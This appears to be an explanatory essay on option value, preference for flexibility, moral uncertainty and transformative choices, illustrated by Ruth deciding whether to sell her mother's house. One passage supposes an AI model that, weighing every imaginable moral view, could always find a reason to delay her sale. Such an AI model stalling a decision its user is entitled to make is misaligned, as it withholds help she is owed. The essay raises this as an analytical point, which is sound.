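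If she is unsure only about what she will earn, an analyst can often work out whether option value is positive or negative, since an extra pound normally matters more to someone who is poorer. If she is unsure of her own tastes, there is no such rule. She may become someone who loves walking or someone who doesn't, and these two people may value both parks and money differently. Economic theory doesn't establish which of them will need the money more. *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) gives this as the reason nobody had found a general sign. Each future has a different utility function, and the theory doesn't connect them.

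Richard Bishop avoided the problem in 1982 by assuming that people know what they want but not whether they can get it. Suppose the woman with the bad back is certain to need the park, and there is an even chance that it will close unless she pays. Her payment removes an even chance of losing £100, so the calculation is the same as before, and she will pay £52.80. When tastes are known and the payment makes supply certain, a risk-averse person's option value is never negative.

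Freeman soon pointed out that this was only one kind of uncertain supply. Suppose the park will certainly close if she doesn't pay, but has an even chance of surviving if she does. She would then pay about £46.90 for an expected benefit of £50. In *Adaptation and the Option Value of Uncertain Environmental Resources*, Shogren and Crocker (1990) weakened the result further by showing that option value need not be positive if people can adapt and protect themselves against the loss.

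Bishop's case also differs from the one that had worried conservationists. Larson and McConnell use the example of Hells Canyon, where a dam on the Snake River would have destroyed a unique gorge. Nobody doubted what the dam would do, but people's tastes might change, so it was unclear how much they would later want the gorge. Economists can learn how people deal with an uncertain supply from, for example, anglers who don't know how many fish they will catch. But Larson and McConnell found "practically no experience" with decisions in which people are unsure of their own future preferences.

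In principle, a person can estimate c for herself. If she would give up at most £3 in the future where she wants the park to gain £1 in the equally likely future where she doesn't, her c is 3. But she has to imagine having tastes she doesn't have yet, so her estimate will be rough.

### Who pays, and when

Even if nobody can tell whether option value is positive or negative, a government still has to decide which number to use. Schmalensee recommended the expected surplus because it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and nothing better was available in practice. Peter Bohm objected in 1975 that officials don't know how likely each person is to want the park, so they can't calculate the expected surplus either. They could at least try to find out the option price by selling access in advance or asking people what they would pay.

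In *On Supply Side Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989) make a better objection to Schmalensee's advice: "an ambiguous bias is not a random one". Errors cancel out only if they are unrelated. If most users of a city park can't afford to go anywhere else, the expected surplus will understate the park's value to nearly all of them, and adding up more visitors will make the total error larger. Graham-Tomasi and Myers also describe a way to limit the error, which they credit to Daniel Feenberg and Edwin Mills. An analyst who knows roughly how much the marginal utility of money varies can put bounds on the option price. In the two-futures example, if c is between 0.9 and 1.1, the option price is between £47.60 and £52.60, so £50 is close enough.

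Graham gives the most careful defence of option price in *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, arguing that it is exactly the right measure when people are similar, the risk is collective and the cost is certain. A risk is collective if it turns out the same way for everybody. One of Graham's examples is a dam that is worth more to farmers in a dry year than in a wet one. If the dam costs the same in both kinds of year, the farmers have to raise that sum in both. Similar farmers can do this without being worse off than with no dam only if each one's share is no more than the option price.

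Graham gives a different answer for individual risks, where one person's luck is independent of another's. Payments from a large crowd will then be close to their average, so Graham uses the payment scheme with the highest average that people would accept. Suppose there are many people like the woman with £500. If the park is a treat, passes bring in £47.50 a head, but a gate fee of £100 brings in an average of £50, because people pay only when they get something for it. If the park is a remedy for a bad back, passes bring in £52.80 and the gate fee still brings in £50. Graham's measure is the higher figure in each case, £50 for the treat and £52.80 for the remedy. For Yellowstone, Graham suggests combining a visitor charge with a tax that people pay whether or not they visit.

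Some economists hoped to avoid the question by using a result that Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published in 1970. They showed that the cost of bearing a public project's risk almost disappears when a government spreads it over a very large number of people, so society can act as if it were risk-neutral. Partly for this reason, Reiling and Anderson concluded that adjustments for option value were probably not worth making. Spreading the cost makes each person's payment small, which removes premiums like the £2.80, since those come from putting a large sum at risk. But people may still need money more in one future than in the other. If the benefit were £1 instead of £100, a person whose c is 3 would still pay only 25p for an expected benefit of 50p.

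According to the textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value*, economists now generally regard option price as the correct measure in theory, but analysts almost always use expected surplus in practice. Graham-Tomasi explains that economists tried hard to determine the sign of option value because surveys that ask people for their option price are expensive. If option value were never negative, any park whose expected surplus covered its cost would be worth keeping, and analysts could skip the survey. They can't take this shortcut without knowing the sign.

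### What Ruth should pay for the promise

The promise to sell the house back is worth 45 points to Ruth in one future and nothing in the other, so the most she should pay for it is 45 ÷ (1 + c) points. If money will matter equally to her in both futures, the most she should pay is £54,000.

Suppose instead that she is mostly unsure about her work. If her firm lets her work from anywhere, she will want to live in her mother's house, and she will have a good salary. If she loses her job, she will have to stay in the city to look for another, and a pound will be worth three times as much to her. The promise is now worth 11.25 points, or £27,000. She should pay half as much for it as before, even though she is just as unsure and the promise would help her just as often.

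She might instead want the house because she can no longer afford to rent anywhere else. Then she should pay more than £54,000, but never more than £60,000 (25 points), the limit she reaches when c is 0.8. If c is lower still, keeping the house is better than selling it without the promise, even if she ends up having to sell for 10 points, so the promise is worth less again.

The £54,000 is also Ruth's quasi-option value, which is never negative, but it doesn't follow that she should pay that much or more for a promise she pays for in both futures. Keeping the money also keeps her options open, because she can spend it later on whatever she turns out to want, including rent while she looks for work, and not only on the right to buy back one house.

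So if her assistant knows only that she is unsure what she will want, it has no reason to pay more for the promise than the average gain, and may have reason to pay less. Before it agrees to a fee, it should ask her what her life would be like if she wanted the house and if she didn't, and in which case she would miss the money more.

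## How can someone plan for preferences they do not yet know?

Ruth knows that she will either want to live in her mother's house or not, and she can put a figure on each possibility. Most people who are unsure what they will want couldn't draw up such a list, but they can often say which choices they would like to have later. Economists have built a theory on how a person ranks menus of options, instead of single options, and what that ranking implies about the person's future tastes.

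Tjalling Koopmans raised the question in the early 1960s and published an essay on it, *On Flexibility of Future Preferences*, in 1964. A planner might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though it would not be the cheapest way to make any particular mix of them. This is sensible if the planner's own priorities may change. Koopmans thought the idea was important for long-range planning but admitted that it was hard to formalize.

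### Fish, lamb or both

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, found a way to plan for preferences a person does not yet know. Suppose Ruth is booking a dinner three months away and has to tell the kitchen now which dishes to have ready. If she knew she would want fish, a menu of fish and lamb would be worth the same to her as fish alone. If she prefers having both to either one alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

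Kreps's theorem covers a finite number of dishes and needs three conditions:

- Ruth can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent with one another.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding some dishes to a menu gains her nothing, adding them still gains her nothing after the menu has grown in other ways.

For example, if a diner gains nothing from adding soup to a menu with fish, she also gains nothing from adding it to a menu with fish and lamb. The natural explanation is that whenever she wanted soup, she would want fish at least as much.

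Anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and would later choose the best dish for whichever taste she turned out to have. If U(b, s) is the value of dish b under taste s, a menu is worth

V(menu) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where the sum runs over all the tastes. The table gives an example with two of them.

| Menu | Best dish under taste 1 | Best dish under taste 2 | Value of the menu |
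|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Lamb | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fish and lamb | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Having both is worth 2 more than having fish alone. This is another form of quasi-option value, because the formula adds up the best outcomes instead of taking the best total.

The theorem starts from a ranking that Ruth already has and infers her possible tastes from it, so she can't use it to decide how much to pay for a longer menu. But it does show that someone can plan coherently without knowing what might change her mind. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) developed the theory mainly for such people. Ruth might keep the house without any idea of what would bring her back to it, because she need only accept that she might someday be glad she kept it.

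### The missing probabilities

The numbers in the table combine how likely a taste is with how much it would matter. Under taste 1, fish is worth 10 and lamb 4. That could mean an even chance of a taste under which they are worth 20 and 8, or a one-in-five chance of a taste under which they are worth 50 and 20. Ruth would rank the menus the same way in either case, so nobody could tell from her ranking which was true.

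Someone who only has to choose a menu doesn't need to know the probability and the size of the gain separately. Keeping the house gives Ruth an even chance of gaining 45 points, or 22.5 on average. A one-in-four chance of gaining 90 has the same average, so it would justify the same decision. But her assistant would need to know the two separately once it learned more about the probability. If a new job made it certain that she would want to live in the house, keeping it would gain her 45 points in the first case and 90 in the second.

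In Kreps's version, even the list of tastes is uncertain. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who simply prefers longer menus. With three dishes, tastes A, B and C explain her ranking of the menus, and so do tastes D, E and F.

| Dish | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tart | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

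With tastes A to C, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With tastes D to F, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. The ranking is the same, although the two lists have no taste in common.

Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu offers fish or a coin toss between lamb and tart, and the kitchen proposes to add a coin toss between fish and lamb. A diner whose possible later tastes are A to C has no use for the new toss, because something already on the menu is always at least as good. A diner whose possible later tastes are D to F might want it, because under taste E it is worth 1.5 on average, while fish and the original toss are worth 1 each. Her reaction to the offer therefore shows which list is right. Dekel and colleagues prove that the list is essentially unique if her later tastes follow the usual rules of expected utility. They also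 define one person as more uncertain than another if she cares about every menu addition the other cares about, and perhaps more. They show that the more uncertain person's list must be at least as long.

They still could not recover the probabilities, because one can always halve the chance of a taste and double its importance. They suggest that it would help if the person valued something, such as money, equally under every taste, since that would provide a fixed standard of comparison. But people don't always value money equally in different futures, as the example of the woman who loses her job showed.

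Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, instead uses news, such as the weather, to separate how likely a person is to want an option from how much it would be worth to them if they did. Suppose Ruth will want either fish or lamb and would get nothing from the other. Having fish on the menu is worth 6 to her on a warm evening and 2 on a cold one. Having lamb on the menu is worth 1 on a warm evening and 3 on a cold one. If the weather changes only how likely she is to want each dish, only one set of values and probabilities fits all four numbers. Fish is worth 8 when she wants it and lamb is worth 4, and the chance that she will want fish is three quarters on a warm evening and one quarter on a cold one.

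In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver propose also observing what people later choose from the menus they picked. If Ruth always asks for both dishes to be available and takes the lamb one time in ten, we learn how often she wants it. Her choices can also reveal tastes she failed to foresee. An assistant that orders her dinners could collect such records, but not for a decision she will make at most once, such as selling her mother's house.

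### When a smaller menu is better

Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse, but people who keep no biscuits in the house seem to prefer a shorter one because it spares them temptation. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants a vegetarian dish but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime, so she may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

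Gul and Pesendorfer use two measures. The commitment value u is how good a dish is if it is the only one available, and the temptation value v is how strongly she will crave it. A menu is then worth

max(u + v) − max(v).

She chooses the dish with the highest u + v, and she incurs a self-control cost if it isn't the most tempting one. Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. With both on the menu, she picks the vegetarian dish, because its total is 10 and the hamburger's is 7. The self-control cost of resisting the hamburger is 3, so the menu is worth 7 to her, compared with 10 for a menu with only the vegetarian dish. If the hamburger's temptation value, v, were 8, she would give in, and the menu would be worth 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

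An older approach, which goes back to a 1955 article by Robert Strotz, treats the woman in the morning and the woman at lunchtime as two selves with conflicting preferences. Removing the hamburger then helps one self at the expense of the other, so it is unclear whether she is better off overall. Gul and Pesendorfer treat her as one person whose preferences don't change and who is clearly better off without the temptation. That is plausible for hamburgers but would be less plausible for Ruth's wish to live in the house, because if she comes to want that, it isn't obvious that her present view should overrule that later wish.

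Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that combining two menus never produces one that is better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that this rules out some ordinary temptations. In an example from their earlier article, one cupboard holds a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another holds a healthy snack and a salty one. A person who craves sugar on some days and salt on others may find a cupboard with all three snacks worse than either of the other two cupboards.

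Their 2001 theory allows for this by letting some future tastes count against a menu. Ruth adds up the value of the best dish under each taste she would like to be able to act on, then subtracts the value of the best dish under each taste she would rather not indulge. In the additive version of the theory, each taste counts either for or against a menu, and you can tell which from her ranking of menus.

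### How much freedom to leave oneself

A person can need flexibility and commitment at the same time. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) study someone who has to divide her money between this year and next. Her need for money this year, θ, is uncertain, and only she will observe it. She will also be tempted to overspend. In advance, she wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), where c is what she spends this year, k is what she saves, and U and W measure what the money is worth to her in each year. When she chooses, she will maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where a lower β means a stronger temptation.

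Suppose she has £9,900, her savings earn no interest, and each doubling of her spending in a year is worth the same to her. Her need is equally likely to be low (θ = 0.8) or high (θ = 1.2). Her best plan is to spend £4,400 if it is low and £5,400 if it is high. What she should allow herself depends on β:

- If β is above about 0.82, she should permit just those two amounts. She will then pick the right one each time, because £5,400 is too big a jump to tempt her when her need is low.
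- If β is between 0.67 and 0.82, she should still leave herself two choices, but she has to permit more spending than she thinks best.
- If β is below 0.67, she should fix her spending at £4,950 whatever happens. Any choice that would help her in a bad year would tempt her too much in a good one.

The 0.67 is the ratio of the low need to the high one, so commitment is better when the temptation is large compared with what she might learn about her needs. Amador and colleagues show that when needs vary over a continuous range, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving that binds when her need is very high. Near the top of the range, she would want to spend more than her earlier self would approve of at any level of need, so freedom there has no benefit. For many patterns of need, a minimum is the only rule required, and she can decide everything else later.

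Ruth could use such a rule if she feared selling cheaply after a bad week. She could tell her assistant to refuse any offer below a certain price for a year and leave everything else open. But she would have to judge her weakness correctly. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people often choose the wrong commitment contract, because they don't know how inconsistent they are, and end up worse off. A rule meant to protect her from a bad week could prevent Ruth from selling when she needed the money.

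### Tastes of people not yet born

A society that uses up oil or forests has to guess what later generations will care about. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) presented this uncertainty as a potentially powerful motive for conservation. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, found that in some cases it provides no motive to conserve.

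They first consider a resource, such as oil, that people value only when they use it. At some unknown date, its value will rise by a fraction α with probability q, or fall by a fraction β (unrelated to the β for temptation). On average, its value is multiplied by

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ is 1, society should use the oil exactly as fast as if tastes were never going to change.

A two-generation example shows why. Suppose there are 100 barrels, and each doubling of consumption is worth the same to either generation. If the next generation is equally likely to value oil 50% more or 50% less than the present one, Γ is 1 and the present generation should leave 50 barrels. If the two possibilities are instead 50% more and 10% less, Γ is 1.2 and it should leave about 55. The next generation will burn whatever it inherits, so learning its tastes changes no decision, and only the average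 matters. The same is true of the full model, because raising the value of all oil proportionally doesn't change how fast people should use it.

They then consider a forest that people also value while it stands, so later generations can act on their own tastes. Suppose the timber is worth 50 whenever someone fells it, and the standing forest will be worth either 90 or 10 to the next generation, with equal chances. Felling it now brings 50. If the present generation leaves it, the next will keep it if it is worth 90 and fell it if it is worth 10, so leaving it is worth ½ × 90 + ½ × 50 = 70. The average value of the standing forest is also 50, so the whole gain of 20 comes from uncertainty about tastes.

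In Beltratti and colleagues' model, society can keep any amount of forest. It should always keep some, but this may be more or less than it would keep if tastes were fixed, and it will be less if a rise in appreciation is unlikely enough. They conclude that uncertainty about future preferences is a reason to conserve only if people expect those preferences to become stronger on average. That is right for the oil but seems too strong for the forest. They suspect that a forest calls for more caution, because a generation that cares little for it can still use the timber, but they could not prove it. Ruth's house resembles the forest, because she can sell it if she doesn't want to live in it.

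### When the doubt is about right and wrong

If Ruth finds next year that she prefers fish, then fish is the better dinner for her. Values are different because she can be mistaken about them. Suppose she half believes that she owes it to her mother to keep the house in the family, and half believes that she ought to sell it and give the money to people who need it more. Whichever view she holds next year could still be wrong.

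In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) hold that where moral views allow it, a person should treat moral doubt like any other doubt and choose the option with the highest expected value, using her confidence in each view as its probability. They use this account to explain why moral information is valuable. An argument, book or conversation that might change what she thinks she ought to do is valuable for the same reason that a river survey is valuable to a ministry planning a dam.

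Suppose that, on the charitable view, selling the house and giving the money away is worth 10 if done now and 9 if done in a year, while keeping the house is worth 0. On the family view, keeping it is worth D and selling it is worth 0. Ruth is equally confident in the two views, so selling now has an expected value of 5. If a year of reflection would settle the question, waiting has an expected value of ½ × 9 + ½ × D. She should therefore wait rather than sell now if D is greater than 1, which means that breaking a duty to her mother matters more than a tenth as much as withholding the gift.

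It is less clear how to put a value on D. Ruth could compare living in the house with letting it in pounds, but her two moral views have no exchange rate between them, and the family view may imply only that selling is wrong, not how wrong. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right way to decide depends on how much information the views provide about the options. If the views only rank the options, the problem resembles an election in which each view has votes in proportion to her confidence in it. If the views also measure how much better one option is than another, but in units that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose "variance voting", which rescales the views so that the values each assigns to the options have the same variance.

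If Ruth rescales over only selling now and keeping the house, D becomes 10 and she should wait. This is a reasonable way to treat views that one can't otherwise compare. However, it gives the family view as much weight as the charitable one even if, on the family view, selling is a minor lapse.

She might do better to find something that matters equally on both views, much as Dekel and colleagues suggested using money to compare tastes. Suppose paying for a sick cousin's operation would be good on both views. If the gift matters as much as ten such operations on the charitable view, and keeping the house matters as much as two on the family view, then D is 2. This assumes the operation matters equally on both views, which someone could dispute for the same reasons as before.

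Large stakes create a further problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Even if Ruth had only 1% confidence in the family view, she should still wait if D is above 99, which would make keeping the house about ten times as important as the whole gift. Almost any irreversible step is a terrible wrong on some imaginable moral view, so an assistant that gave weight to every such view could always find a reason to wait. It could also find views on which waiting is a terrible wrong, for instance because people the money would have saved will die this year.

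Reflection may also fail to lead her to the truth. If D is 5, and Ruth will follow whatever she concludes after a year, waiting is better than selling now only if her conclusion has at least a 71% chance of being right. If D is 2, the chance must be at least 91%. She can't easily check how likely she is to be right. A diner learns whether she wanted the lamb by eating it, but if Ruth becomes more confident in a moral view, it may be because she has heard better arguments for it or because she has got used to it.

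## What if people find out what they value only by committing?

A diner who doesn't know whether she likes lamb can order it and lose only one dinner if she dislikes it. Trying something out is riskier when the trial is hard to undo. Until now, Ruth's learning has been independent, because she has expected to know her mind within a year whatever she did in the meantime. If she can learn only by taking all or part of the step she is unsure about, her learning is dependent, and she may learn nothing by waiting.

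### Clearing a forest to find out what it is worth

Two articles made this point about land in 1984. Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* and Freeman's paper that got the sign of quasi-option value wrong both showed that a planner who can learn only by developing should develop at least a little now. Waiting would give her no new information. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this point and thought it needed no algebraic proof.

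It is harder to say how much she should develop. Freeman assumed she would learn everything from any amount of development. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assumed instead that her chance of learning rises with the area she develops. They also assumed that she might learn without developing anything, for example from research.

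Suppose she has 100 hectares of forest, and keeping a hectare for the first period costs her £3,000 in lost income. In the second period, a standing hectare will be worth either £10,000 more than a cleared one or £20,000 less, with equal probability. On average it will be worth £5,000 less, so if she expects no news, she should clear the whole forest today. The table applies Attanasi and Montesano's model to these invented figures.

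| How she can learn what the forest is worth | Hectares to clear now | Gain over clearing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research is certain to tell her | 0 | £200,000 |
| Clearing one hectare is certain to tell her | 1 | £198,000 |
| Each hectare she clears adds 1 percentage point to her chance of learning | 80 | £20,000 |
| Research has a 50% chance of telling her | 100 | £0 |
| Research has a 50% chance, and each hectare she clears adds half a point | 60 | £40,000 |

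If one hectare is enough, dependent learning hardly differs from independent learning, because she gives up £2,000 for the trial and keeps the rest of the forest until she knows. But if each hectare adds only one percentage point, she has to destroy most of the forest to learn its value.

The last two rows show that the chance to learn from clearing can lead her to clear less. When only research can inform her, it is too unlikely to succeed to justify keeping land at £3,000 a hectare, so she clears everything. When clearing can inform her too, she keeps 40 hectares. Attanasi and Montesano call the gain from this extra source the "testing value", and they show that it often saves land when land is expensive to keep. When land is cheap to keep, it can lead to more clearing. At £1,000 a hectare, she should keep the whole forest if only research can inform her, but clear 20 hectares if clearing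 can inform her as well.

Fisher and Hanemann's main reply to Freeman was that planners seldom have to commit in order to learn. An oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But most arguments about quasi-option value concern the harm from development or the benefits of preservation, and people usually learn about those from separate research. Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving a place than by developing it, which strengthens the case for holding back.

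Attanasi and Montesano give a counterexample. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. Felling more reveals more, but it is a poor way to learn because the species may be gone by the time the answer is clear. Fisher and Hanemann say that only evidence can settle which kind of learning applies in a given case, and that if learning is dependent, the size of the necessary trial matters most.

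### Living in the house to find out

To learn what she wants, Ruth might need only time, or she might have to live in the house or lose it. The table assumes that she is certain to learn if she does what is necessary.

| What it takes for Ruth to learn | Selling now | Keeping the house empty for a year | Living in it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 60 | 77.5 | 77.5, less the cost of moving in |
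| Living there | 60 | 55 | 77.5, less the cost of moving in |
| Losing it | 60 | 55 | 55, less the cost of moving in |

If she has to live in the house to find out what she wants, leaving it empty while she waits is her worst option, because she would lose 5 points by selling late and learn nothing. Moving in for a year is worth up to 17.5 points to her, or £42,000, which would outweigh a good deal of upheaval. If the upheaval took away only 4 points, she should move in as long as she had more than a 40% chance of learning what she wants.

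Ruth's learning depends on what she does, but not on the irreversible step of selling. She learns by using the house, and she can still sell it afterwards. Freeman's result applies to a planner who learns by clearing land, so it gives Ruth a reason to use the house but not to sell it.

She may not need a whole year. Suppose each month in the house has an even chance of settling the question and takes 1 point off her total, and the price falls steadily from 60 to 55 over the year. If she has to fix the length of her stay in advance, one month is worth 68.7 points, four months 73.9 and a whole year 65.5. She learns most of what she will ever learn in the first few months, and after that she mainly loses points confirming it.

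Even a short stay in the house could help. If the offer lapses on Friday and she has no other way of learning, she could stay there for a night or two first and see how she feels. Suppose that feeling were right 70% of the time. She could then keep the house if she liked it and sell for 60 if she didn't, and this plan would be worth ½ × 70 + ½ × 60 = 65. The stay would add 5 points, or £12,000, to the value of selling immediately. If the feeling were right no more than 60% of the time, the stay would be worth nothing, because she should sell whatever she felt.

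Some people discover what a place meant to them only after they lose it. If Ruth is one of them, she will learn too late to use the knowledge. Waiting a year is then worth 55 and selling now is worth 60, so she should sell, even though there is an even chance she will regret it. The buyer's promise to sell the house back for 55 would make the sale a trial and raise the value of selling now to 82.5, less the fee. She could also rent the house out for a year and live as if she had sold it, though this may not work if she knows she still owns it.

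### When the trial changes the person

After a year in the house, Ruth will have got to know the neighbours and planted something in the garden. If she then wants to stay, she may have discovered a wish she already had, or the year may have given her a new one. The sums so far assume she discovered it, since they treat "she wants to live there" as a fact about her that she doesn't yet know.

A trial year in the house can show Ruth what she already wanted only if it could have turned out differently. If anyone who lived there for a year would grow fond of the place, she learns nothing from her own fondness about what she wanted before. She could predict that fondness today, and her decision would be whether to become a person who loves the house.

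The philosopher L. A. Paul made such decisions a distinct subject of study in a 2014 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul holds that some experiences teach people what something is like when nothing else could, and that some change people's core preferences. A transformative experience does both. Paul's main example is having a first child. A person can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't say how much it would be worth. They may also come to judge it by preferences they don't have today.

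In the economists' terms, the information comes only after the irreversible step. A woman who puts off having a child can learn whether her partner will stay and what childcare costs, but on Paul's view, waiting can't show her what being a mother would be like for her. The earlier estimate of an 80% chance that she would find her answer in time assumed that she could find it without having a child.

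Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like, so that experience would be a small trial. Paul replies that parenthood may not have been transformative for that person, because the transformation had already happened. This reply keeps her definition intact, but fewer actual decisions fit it. The definition works best for changes such as gaining or losing a sense, which have no obvious rehearsal.

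Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa raise a different objection, that a person can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. If everyone who looks into a certain box is glad they did, but nobody can describe what they saw, it seems rational to look. Sometimes it is enough to know that the alternative is terrible. Rachel McKinnon argues, for example, that a person who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide may have good reason to undergo gender transition without knowing exactly what it will be like.

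Paul answers that people who choose on such grounds rely on values others have assigned, whereas a decision about their own lives should rest on their own values. That is a demand for authenticity more than for rationality. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster can reasonably rely on what other people report.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that a woman can ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. She may have a clear answer to the first question even if she can't put a value on parenthood itself. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of revelation.

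Economists give this discovery no quasi-option value, because a parent who learns what parenthood is like can no longer choose whether to have that child. Paul argues that the discovery can be worth having anyway. A year in the house could have both kinds of value for Ruth. It would help her decide whether to sell, and she might also want to know what it is like to live in her mother's rooms.

An obvious objection is that a wish for revelation is an odd reason to have a child, because it leaves out the child. Paul could reply that the same is true of any self-interested reason. Agnes Callard's objection is harder to answer. If a woman is choosing between having a child and entering a convent, either would reveal something and change her, so a wish for revelation gives her no reason to prefer one revelation to the other.

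Callard proposes that people work towards values they only partly grasp. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of someone who takes a music appreciation class. She must already care a little about classical music or she wouldn't have enrolled, but she can't yet see all that is good about it and hopes to learn. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they are provisional and point to a value she will understand better later.

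Many people come to love music, wine or a profession this way, through a series of small trials, since a student can drop a class after a fortnight. People can't try parenthood and then drop it, but Callard argues that the decision to have a child usually comes late in a long process of thinking and learning about it. Her argument is persuasive for people who have gone through that process, but it gives little help to a couple who have just begun to consider having a child.

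### Giving each self a weight

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. It is unclear whether he chose rightly, because he was content to be the kind of person he had earlier not wanted to become.

In 2019 Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person answer such questions by treating their past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, giving each a weight, and choosing the life with the highest weighted value. If they don't know how their preferences will change, they can use evidence about how other people's preferences changed and weight each possible future self by its probability.

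Suppose the man now values a childless life at 70 and life as a parent at 40. If he has a child, he will come to value life as a parent at 90. If he doesn't, his views will stay as they are. Let w be the weight he gives to his present view, which his past selves shared, and 1 − w the weight of his future self. Having a child is then worth

40w + 90(1 − w),

and remaining childless is worth 70. He should have the child if w is below 40%. If there is only an 80% chance that his preferences will change, and otherwise he will go on valuing parenthood at 40, w must be below 25%.

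Paul objected in 2022 that this treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty was seeing them as oneself. The method also assumes the man can compare a 90 from his later self with a 70 from his present one. If contented parents simply use higher numbers, so that his later 90 equals only 65 on today's scale, he should stay childless whatever weights he picks. Pettigrew suggests a way to match the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as open whether any such comparison succeeds.

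Pettigrew's method makes clear what the man has to decide, and it uses evidence about other parents that Paul's approach largely sets aside. But the man has to choose w now, as someone who doesn't want to be boring. If he already sympathised with his future self, he would pick a lower w, and by the same calculation he should then become that person.

The same method shows how much it matters whether living in the house changes what Ruth values or only helps her discover it. Suppose she is certain to love the house if she moves in for good, and would then value living there at 100, but now values it at only 50. Selling is worth 60 to her either way. She should move in if she gives her present self's valuation less than 80% of the weight. She could learn nothing by waiting that would affect this calculation, so waiting has no quasi-option value.

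### Opting

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could make such decisions rationally. She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Decision theory offers little help with tiny decisions. An Oxford University Press (2021) blog post about her work gives the example of a shopper taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf. The shopper has no reason to prefer one box, so she just picks one.

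What Ullmann-Margalit called "opting" is at the other extreme. A person opts when she knowingly makes a choice that will transform her and that she can't take back, and the life she gave up stays in her mind afterwards. Her standards differ before and after the choice, so there is no neutral point of view from which to judge it. *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit's 1984–85 essay, contrasts this with converting, where something overtakes a person and changes her convictions, and drifting, where she ends up in a new life step by step without noticing that she has committed herself.

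Ullmann-Margalit advised being reasonable where one can't be rational, by making the change less abrupt and easier to reverse. A couple thinking of marrying might live together first. This resembles a small trial, such as a single exploratory oil well, which gives information to someone whose preferences are fixed. But living together also gives the couple time to change gradually.

Small steps can also lead to drifting. Ruth might move in for a month, give up her flat to save the rent, then find work nearby, and after two years be unable to afford to leave. Each step would have been easy to justify, but she would never have decided to live there. She could guard against this by setting a date to decide whether to stay and keeping the flat until then.

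Callard's account counts against Ullmann-Margalit's more general claim. If people grow into most of their big decisions, they seldom make a single leap with nothing to guide them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, if the claim were true, nobody could rationally decide to marry. Ruth Chang offers a middle position. When a person's existing reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit herself to one option, and this commitment gives her a further reason to choose it. On that view, making the choice helps her become the person for whom it is right.

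All these proposals assume that people start with preferences that a big decision might change. McCoy and Ullman (2019) question whether people have such preferences to begin with, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*. If Ruth has never formed a view about living in the house, waiting a year can't reveal one, though it may give her time to form one.

### Can AI make a leap look like a calculation?

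An AI system with data on thousands of people who resemble Ruth could estimate how likely she is to be happy in the house. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, warns that such a forecast can present a choice that will change a person as if it were an ordinary gamble. The system can estimate her chances of success, but not what it will mean to her to become the person who lives that life. Because the advice seems clear and confident, she may stop asking. She will then seem to have opted when she has really converted or drifted, which Ji calls the illusion of opting.

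Ullmann-Margalit's example of the reluctant father supports the first half of this argument. He correctly predicted that having a child would make him boring. Even if he had also foreseen that he would be happy, he would still have had to decide whether the happiness of a man he didn't want to become was a reason to have the child.

An accurate forecast can also mislead. Suppose Ruth learns from the system that 90% of people like her who moved into a parent's house were glad they did, but not that 90% of those who sold were glad too. People often adapt to what they have chosen, so a high figure for one option is little help without the figure for the other. Even with both, she would be comparing the opinions of people whom the two choices may have changed in different ways.

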